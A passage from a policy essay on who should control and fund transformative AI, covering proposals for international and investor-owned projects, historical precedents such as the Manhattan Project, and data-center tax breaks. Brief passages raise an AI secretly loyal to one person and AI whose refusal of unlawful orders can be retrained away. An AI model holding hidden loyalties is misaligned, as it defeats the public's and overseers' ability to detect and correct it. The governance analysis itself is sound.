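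The strongest member could ignore the voting rules, so MacAskill would put half of the computers outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centers. Each founding country would also keep part of the model's encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that none could take a complete copy. He admits that the United States might not agree to let other countries shut down the data centers. Without some similar safeguard, though, the other members would have to trust the United States to follow the rules.

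MacAskill concedes that the plan leaves most of humanity with very little say. *AGI and World Government* defends such coalitions on the grounds that moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. Comparing multiples is sensible if the aim is to avoid one person's whims, but it is an odd way to weigh people's claims to be heard, since the second move brings in more than 7 billion people. The note also cites a survey across 24 countries in which 64% thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That gives some reason to worry about a global vote, though people who want a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one.

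Other designs give countries outside the project less choice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a public-private partnership, and that countries without certified AI rules be barred from importing advanced chips. A barred country would face the risks of a project it had no part in and lose the means to build an alternative.

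MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe. If so, there is less reason to give anyone a monopoly.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an arrangement much closer to the current one. One or more companies would build AGI, and investors everywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The host government, presumably the United States, would set safety rules and could halt dangerous work. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies or tax away their profits.

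Bostrom trusts property law more than a new institution because courts have applied it for centuries. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. A rival country that owns shares also has less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Private investors would pay, which removes the need for massive government funding. But in the version with a single favored company, the government might give it subsidies and tax breaks. Taxpayers would then be paying after all, and the promise about taxes would limit how much they could get back. (Bostrom would allow extra taxes on enormous fortunes, as long as they stay well short of confiscation.)

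He also argues that the model is fairer to the world than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. Global wealth scores 0.89, and share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

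This point is fair about who gets the money but weaker about who has control. A majority of Americans is about 2.1% of humanity. If people held shares in proportion to their wealth, little more than 1% of humanity could outvote everyone else, because the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. The special share classes that Bostrom sketches could make this far worse. One class, which might go to founders, has 1,000 votes a share. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in that class, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders who want to keep control will be reluctant to spread them.

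Wei Dai, who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for fear of adding to the danger, objected that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for the people who created the danger. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. This is a reasonable defense of gains that investors have already made, but it does less to justify new promises about future gains.

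Those promises also weaken an important check on companies. Forethought doubts that a company could rule the world, largely because its government could seize it first. To make seizure harder, Bostrom suggests spreading data centers across several countries and perhaps letting groups of foreign governments switch off those in the United States. These measures would protect a well-run company from a power-hungry president, but they would make it just as hard for a well-run government to stop a power-hungry chief executive.

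Bostrom answers that either the company or the government could stop a dangerous step, while in a government project only the government could. If each would miss one dangerous step in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. But Bostrom also wants politicians and other powerful people to buy shares, to give them a personal reason to protect the company. An official with a fortune invested in the company has the same reason as its managers to approve a profitable product, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

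### Secret projects

All of these checks depend on somebody outside the project knowing what it is doing. Voters can't punish a government for a program they have never heard of, and shareholders can't sue over a decision that nobody disclosed. Even an elected government can keep a project secret from its own legislature, as the US government largely did with the wartime atomic bomb project. Taxpayers funding a secret AI project also couldn't compare its cost with its benefit or object to either.

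The best argument for secrecy is that publicity attracts thieves and rivals. Hadshar and Davidson expect that if the United States openly combined its AI projects, China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal the results. A hidden project might avoid this for a while. But a frontier project needs enormous amounts of electricity and many thousands of chips, so other governments would probably suspect that it existed. They would then have to guess at its purpose, and a wrong guess could be more dangerous than knowing the truth.

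An AI project can get most of its protection against theft without being secret. A bank hides the combination to its vault but publishes its accounts and the names of its directors. An AI project could likewise guard its weights and technical methods while disclosing that it exists, what its systems can do, who gives them orders and what rules they follow. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organizations in 2026, it told the public about the model and explained why access was limited. Some cases are harder. A project that discovers a new weakness in hospital software, for example, should tell the hospital before anyone else. But a short delay for a stated reason is very different from a program that only a few insiders know about.

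Outside experts also need access, because the project may not disclose everything. Hadshar and Davidson worry that an AI could have a hidden loyalty to one person and that this would be harder to detect if every qualified expert worked for the same project.

### People who can refuse

Obedient AI could replace the soldiers and clerks who might refuse a ruler's order, and the engineers who might walk out on a chief executive. Many such people have obeyed terrible orders, but they can restrain a ruler even without a formal veto, because some orders are never given for fear that too many people would refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that once AI has replaced the people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

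The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in DiNapoli (2026), argues that the real limit on American presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". If so, that limit could disappear without any change to the constitution. AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch worked when Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* appeared in the run-up to America's 250th anniversary, so this was still a worry about the future.

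An AI could refuse unlawful orders too. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for constraints that would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But whoever can retrain the AI can make it stop refusing, which would be much harder to do with an army of humans. Such constraints therefore protect people only if no one person can change them.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) relates this problem to the "narrow corridor", a broader theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly equal in strength. A state that is too strong crushes people's freedom, while one that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

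AI could upset the balance between state and society in either direction. It makes surveillance cheap and could let a state enforce every law exactly. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that could roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers regularly do at empty junctions. A state that enforced every law this strictly could make ordinary life miserable, even if few people would mind a more careful car. AI could also give companies and private groups abilities that the state can't match or follow. Ordinary people may lose power too. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Van Noort suggesting that factory work helped democracy because mass protest by factory workers was more likely and cost more to suppress. Workers replaced by AI would have less of that power.

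On this view, a national project risks making the state too strong, while several loosely regulated companies risk leaving it too weak. Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, technical safeguards and rules that can adapt. Their theory is hard to test, because nobody can say in advance how wide the corridor is, and almost any bad outcome would fit one side of it or the other. The theory does suggest that a government that raises a tax to build its own AI should also pay for the courts, auditors and independent researchers that could stop it from misusing the AI, because the project makes the government stronger.

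## Earlier technologies paid for by the public and run by a few

Scenario writers have to guess who would control a taxpayer-funded technology, but governments have funded such technologies before. The closest precedent for a secret government AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Apollo Moon program, the Covid vaccines and the satellite consortium Intelsat had quite different arrangements.

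| Case | What the public paid | Who knew | Who decided | What the public received | What happened to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | The president, some officials and scientists, seven or eight members of Congress | The president and the War Department | The bomb, later reactors and medical isotopes | A civilian commission took over in 1947 |
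| Apollo | $25.8 billion | Everyone | The president and Congress | Six Moon landings and the research behind them | It stayed with NASA, whose budget shrank |
| Covid vaccines | At least $32 billion from the US government for one type alone | Everyone, though parts of the contracts were secret | Governments chose what to buy, companies what to share | Vaccines that saved millions of lives | Companies kept most of the patents and know-how |
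| Intelsat | Mostly indirect, through state telephone companies | Everyone | Members, by the size of their stakes | International calls and live television | Members privatized it in 2001 |

### Hiding the Manhattan Project from Congress

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion, or about $13.50 for each of 140 million Americans. This was less than 1% of what the country spent on the war. More than 80% of the money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them.

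In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. Bush warned that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He also feared that a committee would think the bomb was science fiction. The final cost was almost five times his estimate, and few members of Congress were able to question the increase.

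At first the War Department funded the Manhattan Project with money Congress had approved for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 it needed more than it could divert. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson describes how congressional leaders put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. One senator was called an hour before his briefing and ordered not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson found no one asking about the money in the records of the floor debates.

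Congress voted for the spending, so the tax had the usual legal form. But legislatures approve taxes so that their members can compare the cost with the purpose, and almost no one in Congress knew the purpose.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee that approved military spending, came closest to finding out about the atomic bomb project. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a meeting with him that February, when the project had already spent $1.2 billion. Engel said he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Afterwards Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which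 he expected would satisfy Engel "for the time being". The department had refused to let Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime waste, send inspectors. Truman learned the details only after he became president.

The case for this secrecy is obvious, since the country was at war and a careless remark in Congress could have told Germany what the Americans were building. Wellerstein notes that Truman did let something slip to a constituent. But the secrecy was much better at keeping information from Congress than from foreign governments. Soviet spies were inside Los Alamos, and according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a Soviet physicist had already guessed that the research was secret because American journals had stopped printing articles about the atomic nucleus. Aftergood (2014) counts more than 1,500 leak investigations during the project.

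Secrecy was also convenient for the people in charge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes it as an overwhelming advantage because it let General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later said that such secrecy was essential to avoid interference. These would be reasons to keep a secret from Congress even if there were no risk of an enemy learning it.

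Secrecy also slowed the work. Groves let people know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that this practice, which civilian science administrators had started before the Army took over, had kept the Americans from learning an important fact about uranium. He thought they could otherwise have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard disliked Groves, and nobody can check his estimate, but other scientists complained too.

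The Manhattan Project began because of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one. By then the project had a purpose in the war against Japan, and voters might have been happy to continue it. But because the project was secret, nobody could ask them or tell them that the original reason was gone.

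### The scientists who tried to influence its use

In June 1945 several scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the secretary of war the *Franck Report* (1945). They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries, before using it in war. They also expected other countries to need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.)

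Some people thought the government ought to use the bomb because Congress and the public would demand a return on the tax money spent on it. Franck's group replied that the country also had large stocks of poison gas, and polls showed that people did not want to use them. The argument for using the bomb is worrying for anyone who thinks public funding makes a technology safer, since an expensive project can give officials a reason to use what they have built.

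Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, were advising the government on the same question. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems. That was a fair point, but it supports letting informed elected representatives decide, and very few elected representatives were informed.

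Szilard then wrote a petition to the president, which seventy other Chicago scientists signed. *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) opens with the fact that the American people were unaware of discoveries that might soon affect them. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Officials passed it along until it reached Groves, who held it until August. The secretary of war's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Eugene Rabinowitch, another Chicago scientist, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

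The scientists didn't represent the public either. Franck's group doubted that Americans, if they understood the bomb's effects, would approve of their country using it first. Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% approved of the bombing. Respondents had just heard that the bomb was ending the war and knew little about radiation, so the poll doesn't prove that the scientists were wrong. But a few experts who object to a government's plans may be guessing about public opinion as much as the government is.

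### Two bills for the atom

After Hiroshima the government could no longer hide the bomb, and Congress had to decide who would control it. The War Department's lawyers drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have created a commission with sweeping powers and a strong military influence. Anyone who broke its security rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Groves and Bush testified for the bill, and Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings.

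Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. They had put up with military control during the war, but wanted to exchange ideas freely again in peacetime. They went to Washington, spoke to the press and lobbied senators, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* calls them political activists. Truman withdrew his support from the bill. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that put civilians in charge. Groves objected that its security rules were weak and that it gave civilians custody of the weapons, but Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

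In 1945, some of these scientists could not get a petition to the president. They were no more senior in 1946, but they could now speak in public, and members of Congress knew enough to ask them questions.

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission a near-total monopoly:

- The commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and almost every plant able to make it.
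- Nobody could get a patent on an invention useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, though the government had to compensate people whose existing patents it revoked.
- Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially until the commission had reported to Congress on the likely social and economic effects and ninety days of the session had passed.
- The commission had to refuse or restrict a license that might help to create a private monopoly.

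The Act also put the monopoly under the oversight of elected officials. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The commission needed his approval at least once a year to produce bombs. A new Joint Committee of eighteen members of Congress, no more than ten of them from one party, had a right to be "fully and currently informed" and could compel witnesses to testify. The public had paid for the bomb without knowing it, but its representatives could now inspect the result and have some influence over what came next.

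### How much secrecy survived

McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found that line hard to draw, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The final Act put nearly all information about making or using atomic weapons and energy into a category called Restricted Data. This information was secret unless the commission released it, even if a private scientist had discovered it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* says the controls went beyond any that Congress imposed before or since. The Act allowed the death penalty for people who passed on secrets with intent to harm the country, a harsher penalty than the ten years in prison threatened by an earlier bill that the scientists had fought.

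Part of the hidden budget also survived. Congress could set aside sums that the commission accounted for only by its own certificate, without telling the public what the money bought.

The Joint Committee made a real difference, but it was a small group with access to secrets the public couldn't see. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers secretly recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Most Americans had heard very little of the debate when Truman went ahead three months later. The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. In 1947 it told staff to withhold documents about experiments on human subjects if releasing them might turn public opinion against it or lead to lawsuits. Much of this became public only in the 1990s.

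Civilian control of the weapons weakened too. Under Truman, the commission held almost the entire stockpile, but starting under Eisenhower, the armed forces took custody of nearly all of it. The president alone kept the power to use the weapons, and The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act covered who makes and holds them but not who may use them.

### Apollo's open budget

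President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in a public speech in 1961, and NASA then had to justify its budget every year. Anyone can still check the cost, which Dreier reconstructed from published budget documents in *A new accounting for Apollo*. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts the total up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

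*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) compares Apollo's reputation for having been popular with the polls of the time, most of which don't support it. In 1967, 46% of Americans opposed the goal of landing on the Moon and 43% supported it, according to a Harris poll cited by HuffPost. In April 1970, after two successful landings, Harris asked whether the landings had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 39% said yes and 56% said no, according to The New Atlantis. More than half of the public thought Apollo was worth the expense only around the time of the first landing, in July 1969.

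So the government took a great deal of money for something that most people, when pollsters mentioned the cost, said they wouldn't have bought. I think few people would call this illegitimate.̶

Members of Congress knew what they were voting for when they funded Apollo, voters could replace them, and the program gave NASA very little power over anyone. When enthusiasm and budgets fell, NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings.

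According to Scientific American, the share of people who thought the Moon landing was worth the cost rose from 47% in 1979 to 77% in 1989. Many of those who answered in 1989 had been children in the 1960s, or not yet born, and had never paid for it. It is easy to approve of spending that other people have already paid for, so a government can't justify an unpopular AI tax today by predicting that people will be glad of it in twenty years.

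### Covid vaccines

Lalani and colleagues (2023) found in the *BMJ* that the US government spent at least $31.9 billion developing, making and buying mRNA vaccines, the type sold by Moderna and Pfizer, with most of the money going to doses. Watson and colleagues (2022), at Imperial College London, estimated that all Covid vaccines together saved 14 to 20 million lives in their first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million up to 2024. If the world's governments together spent ten times what the United States did on mRNA vaccines, each life saved would have cost about $130,000 even by the lower estimate, which is better value than most public spending.

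Some of the vaccines would have come without public research money. Pfizer took none from the United States for development, although its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. An American order worth almost $2 billion also guaranteed Pfizer a buyer if the vaccine worked. Moderna depended much more on public money. The US government paid for most of its vaccine's development, and government scientists helped design it. Moderna made over $20 billion in profit across 2021 and 2022.

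The company also kept control of the know-how. It promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers its methods. Scientists in South Africa had to work out a copy from public information while much of Africa waited for doses. The US government could have demanded more when it signed the contracts, but had much less leverage afterwards. Oxford University and AstraZeneca agreed to sell their vaccine without profit during the pandemic, so other terms were possible, at least for some companies.

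Taxpayers therefore got excellent value for their money, but a few companies had a say in who got the vaccine first, even though nobody had voted to give them that power.

### Intelsat

Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Several senators had filibustered the Comsat bill because they thought it gave away technology that taxpayers had funded through NASA. The Senate voted to end the filibuster, which it had not done to any filibuster since 1927.

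Comsat began with 61% of Intelsat's shares and votes and also managed the network. Other members disliked this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's stake to its use of the satellites and barred any member from casting more than 40% of the board's votes. A dominant country had agreed to give up its majority, which is encouraging for people who now propose an international AI project on Intelsat's model.

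But the United States had a particular reason to compromise. Foreign telephone ministries controlled the other end of international calls, so a satellite network would have been worth little without them. A country with the best AI can use it at home without foreign cooperation, so other governments would need a different source of leverage, such as their part in making chips.

Intelsat grew to more than 140 member countries. By the 1990s private competitors were complaining about its privileges and Congress was pressing for a sale. In 2001, after 37 years of shared public ownership, the members turned it into a private company because governments no longer wanted to own it together. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure poorer countries kept their connections. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, it filed for bankruptcy in 2020 with about $15 billion of debt, and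 its rival SES took it over in 2025.

### Mazzucato's claim about risk and reward

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that the public takes the greatest risks in innovation while companies keep the reward. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri. All of these grew out of research that public agencies funded, often long before private investors were interested. She wants governments to keep part of the gain, for instance through shares or loans that companies repay when they succeed, and to spend it on more research.

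Two American loans from around 2010 illustrate the idea. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt and cost taxpayers about $500 million. The carmaker Tesla repaid its $465 million loan early, with interest, so the government lost its right to buy about three million Tesla shares cheaply. At the 2013 price, the government would have gained roughly $240 million on those shares, about half of its loss on Solyndra. By the end of 2021, they would have been worth over $10 billion. Mazzucato's remedy would have far more than covered the Solyndra loss in this case, but only if officials had kept the shares well beyond 2013.

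The internet fits the first half of her claim well. The US military funded its forerunner, ARPANET, from the late 1960s, and the telephone company AT&T turned down a chance to take it over. The government charged no royalties on the internet's basic rules, so anyone could build on them. Google began as a publicly supported research project at Stanford. Stanford, which owned the patent, later sold its Google shares for $336 million, while the federal government received no shares.

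Critics such as Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), reply that paying for early research is not the same as creating the product. Many inventions drew on public grants, but companies still had to find out what people would buy, and lost their own money when they guessed wrong. Critics also say that the public already gets its return through taxes on profits and wages and through better and cheaper products. William Nordhaus estimated that in the second half of the twentieth century, American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers.

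This is a strong reply about money, because if the public gets most of the internet's value, it hardly matters that the Treasury holds no Google shares. The reply is weaker where a company avoids tax (the European Union's highest court ruled in 2024 that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion) or where a patent keeps prices high. Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and a company with the only copy of a very capable AI might keep far more than 2%. Neither side's argument settles who should control the result. Everyone can use the internet's rules for free, yet a handful of companies decide what most people see online.

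The history of AI research supports Mazzucato's argument less clearly. American military agencies paid for much of the field's early work, and a Canadian public program supported Geoffrey Hinton and other neural network researchers from 2004, when few investors were interested. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google soon bought their tiny company for $44 million. But governments also cut funding at times, as Britain did after a critical report in 1973. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from Google in 2017, and private investors paid for the large computers that turned it into a product. Taxpayers' early spending was small compared with what investors spent later, so this history supports some public share in the gains, but a much smaller one than the bomb's history would.

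### What the analogies prove

Four cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens, because people remember these projects for having worked. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can spend a fortune without telling its legislature, and Apollo shows that it can run a vast technical project in the open. Japan's government spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which aimed to build advanced AI in the 1980s and produced little that anyone bought. Someone who compared a national AI project with Fifth Generation would expect a very different return from someone who compared it with Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

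AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The government had paid for the bomb and already owned the plants when Congress wrote the 1946 Act, so handing them to a civilian commission was fairly simple. Private investors own today's AI companies, and a government that wanted the same monopoly would have to compensate them or persuade the courts that it didn't have to. It also couldn't control AI by owning the material. The commission could count its uranium, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them. Chips are easier to count, but businesses everywhere use them for ordinary work.

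Leader proposes combining the Manhattan Project's intensity with Apollo's public engagement and ARPANET's openness to avoid the old mistakes. A special tax on technology companies would fund the work, which would at least put the burden on those most likely to profit. The combination may be harder than it sounds, since the Manhattan Project was fast partly because the people running it didn't have to explain what they were doing. Apollo was fast and open, but everyone could see its goal, and it had no secrets that could arm an enemy on the scale of the Manhattan Project's.

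The timing of the 1946 reform is probably the most useful warning. Congress took control from the Army a year after the bomb had destroyed two cities, and it could because the Army needed its money and obeyed the law. If the first people to build transformative AI no longer needed money or obedience from others, a legislature that waited until the AI was built might have no leverage over them.

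## What taxpayers already give AI developers and what they get back

Congress could set terms for atomic energy because the Army still needed congressional funding. American governments already give AI companies and their suppliers billions of dollars a year, but mostly on terms that legislators wrote before the AI boom. The clearest example is state sales tax exemptions for data centers.

### Tax breaks for data centers

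A company that buys $1 billion of computers in a state with a 6% sales tax would ordinarily owe $60 million in tax. Thirty-eight states offer data centers some kind of tax incentive, and most of them waive this tax. The waiver usually has no cap, so its cost depends on how much the companies buy. Companies also have to keep replacing their equipment. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that heavily used AI equipment may last as little as three years, and that a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on machinery.

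Forecasters badly underestimated the cost of data center tax breaks. The Texas figures below come from *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026) and *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The Ohio figures come from Fortune (2026), and Georgia's come from a release that AutoInformed carried from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies.

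| State | Earlier forecast of lost tax | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | At most $14 million over two years (made in 2013) | At least $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026 |

Texas legislators voted for a small tax break that has since grown very large without a vote on the increase. In 14 states, voters can't find out what the exemption costs because the state publishes no full annual figure. Even so, nobody hid these sums the way the War Department hid the cost of the atomic bomb.

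In return, the states ask for investment and sometimes for jobs. Data centers employ few people once they are running. In Ohio, Amazon promised 1,058 jobs, but pledges for the other facilities averaged about 30 jobs each, according to Signal Ohio. In Washington State, *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) found that an exemption for urban counties had saved companies $42.4 million. The companies reported adding 53 family-wage jobs, which is $800,000 a job. They had used the exemption only to refurbish existing buildings, so the auditors advised the legislature to let it expire.

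Georgia's headline numbers look better. WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* gives 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operating jobs in 2025. But the state's auditors at DOAA estimate that 70% of Georgia's data centers would exist without the exemption, which leaves it responsible for 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operating jobs. The state gave up about $289,000 in fiscal 2025 for each of those operating jobs. It also got back about $41 million in state tax, or 9 cents for each dollar forgone. (DOAA's own summary puts the return at 4%, which doesn't match the revenue it lists.)

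### Two Virginia reports

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and two of its public bodies disagree about whether its sales and use tax exemption for data centers pays for itself. The legislature's auditors say the exemption returns 22 cents in state tax per dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) says state and local governments together get back $1.70 per dollar.

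Part of the gap comes from local taxes, which the auditors left out. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in local taxes from data centers this year. As in Effingham, the host county can gain a lot of revenue while taxpayers elsewhere in the state make up the loss.

The rest depends mainly on how many data centers would have come anyway. The department's $1.70 counts tax from all of them. When it asks what would happen without the exemption, it assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere, a figure from a 2019 review. (A later analysis went as high as 100%.)

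For investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025, the department expects state and local governments to collect $5.3 billion in tax over five years, after waiving $3.2 billion of sales tax. If instead 70% of the investment would have come without the exemption, as in Georgia, Virginia would have collected 70% of both amounts without it, or $6.0 billion in total. The exemption would then have cost Virginia about $0.7 billion. It would break even if about 38% of the investment depended on it.

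Even 90% would not mean that the exemption led companies to build more AI. A company that leaves Virginia over a tax bill will probably build in Ohio or Texas. The states are mostly paying to change where data centers get built, so the country gets much less for the money than any one state thinks it is getting.

Many tax economists think sales taxes should fall on what people consume, not on the tools businesses use to produce it. This is a reasonable argument for the exemptions, but it applies to every industry's equipment. It doesn't justify a state exempting servers while taxing a bakery's ovens.

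Residents also pay through their power bills. Hong cites a Georgia Tech study which found that when a data center opened, employment rose about 3.5% and wages 5%, while electricity prices rose about 5%. Such trade-offs have made the exemptions unpopular. By June 2026, about two dozen of the 38 states were considering cutting them back, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026), and Ohio's governor had paused new ones.

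None of these exemptions gives the public a say in how companies use the computers, so a company that meets its investment target may train any model it likes.

### How a grant to Intel became a shareholding

The federal government has put much more money into chip factories, though only some of the chips are for AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for these factories, and a separate tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on a qualifying plant. Congress raised that credit from 25% to 35% in July 2025, so a $10 billion factory can now cost taxpayers $3.5 billion. In return, the public gets factories, jobs, and some protection if a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

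Intel, which mostly makes processors for ordinary computers and servers, was one of the largest winners of grants. In August 2025 the Commerce Department turned the unpaid part of its award into a purchase of shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 22 sets out the terms:

- The government pays Intel $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military.
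- It receives up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. A third party holds 158.7 million of them until Intel receives the military money.
- It can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business within five years.
- It could not sell any shares for the first year, and may now sell them only through large public offerings.

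The public has done well financially so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the full holding at about $61 billion on June 22, 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The November value is still about $15 billion more than the government agreed to pay, and Intel would otherwise have received the government's payment as a gift. The government could not have sold at the peak because sales were banned for the first year, until late August.

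The public gained much less control. Intel describes the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must vote as the board recommends on nominees and proposals. It can vote freely only where the law requires it, or where a proposal would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government.

This makes Intel's managers harder to remove. If all shares vote and the taxpayers' 10% always back the board, critics need more than half of the total vote from the remaining 90%. That means winning about 56% of the other votes instead of 50%.

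The government also gave up conditions that had come with the grant. According to a second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, Intel no longer has to reach project milestones to be paid, share unusually high cash flow from the factories, or follow the grant's workforce rules beyond what the law requires. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.9 billion on the projects, so the milestones had already served part of their purpose. Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expansion in certain foreign countries remain.

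The government may have more influence than the deal's formal terms suggest. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Court documents suggest that the Commerce Department told Intel the stake was not up for negotiation (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). The documents come from shareholder Richard Paisner's lawsuit against Intel's board and the department. A judge will hear the case on December 10 (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026).

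An official who can threaten a company's grant or its chief executive's job has power over the company, regardless of the voting agreement. Outsiders can't easily inspect or contest that power. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, favor public shareholdings but complain that there was almost no public debate about the Intel deal. The administration has since announced similar deals with more than two dozen companies. Intel warned investors that Congress or a court might later find the transaction unauthorized.

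### The guarantee that OpenAI said it did not want

Governments can also support a company by guaranteeing its loans. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company wanted banks, investors and perhaps government to help pay for its computers. She described the government's possible role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". By then, OpenAI had made commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

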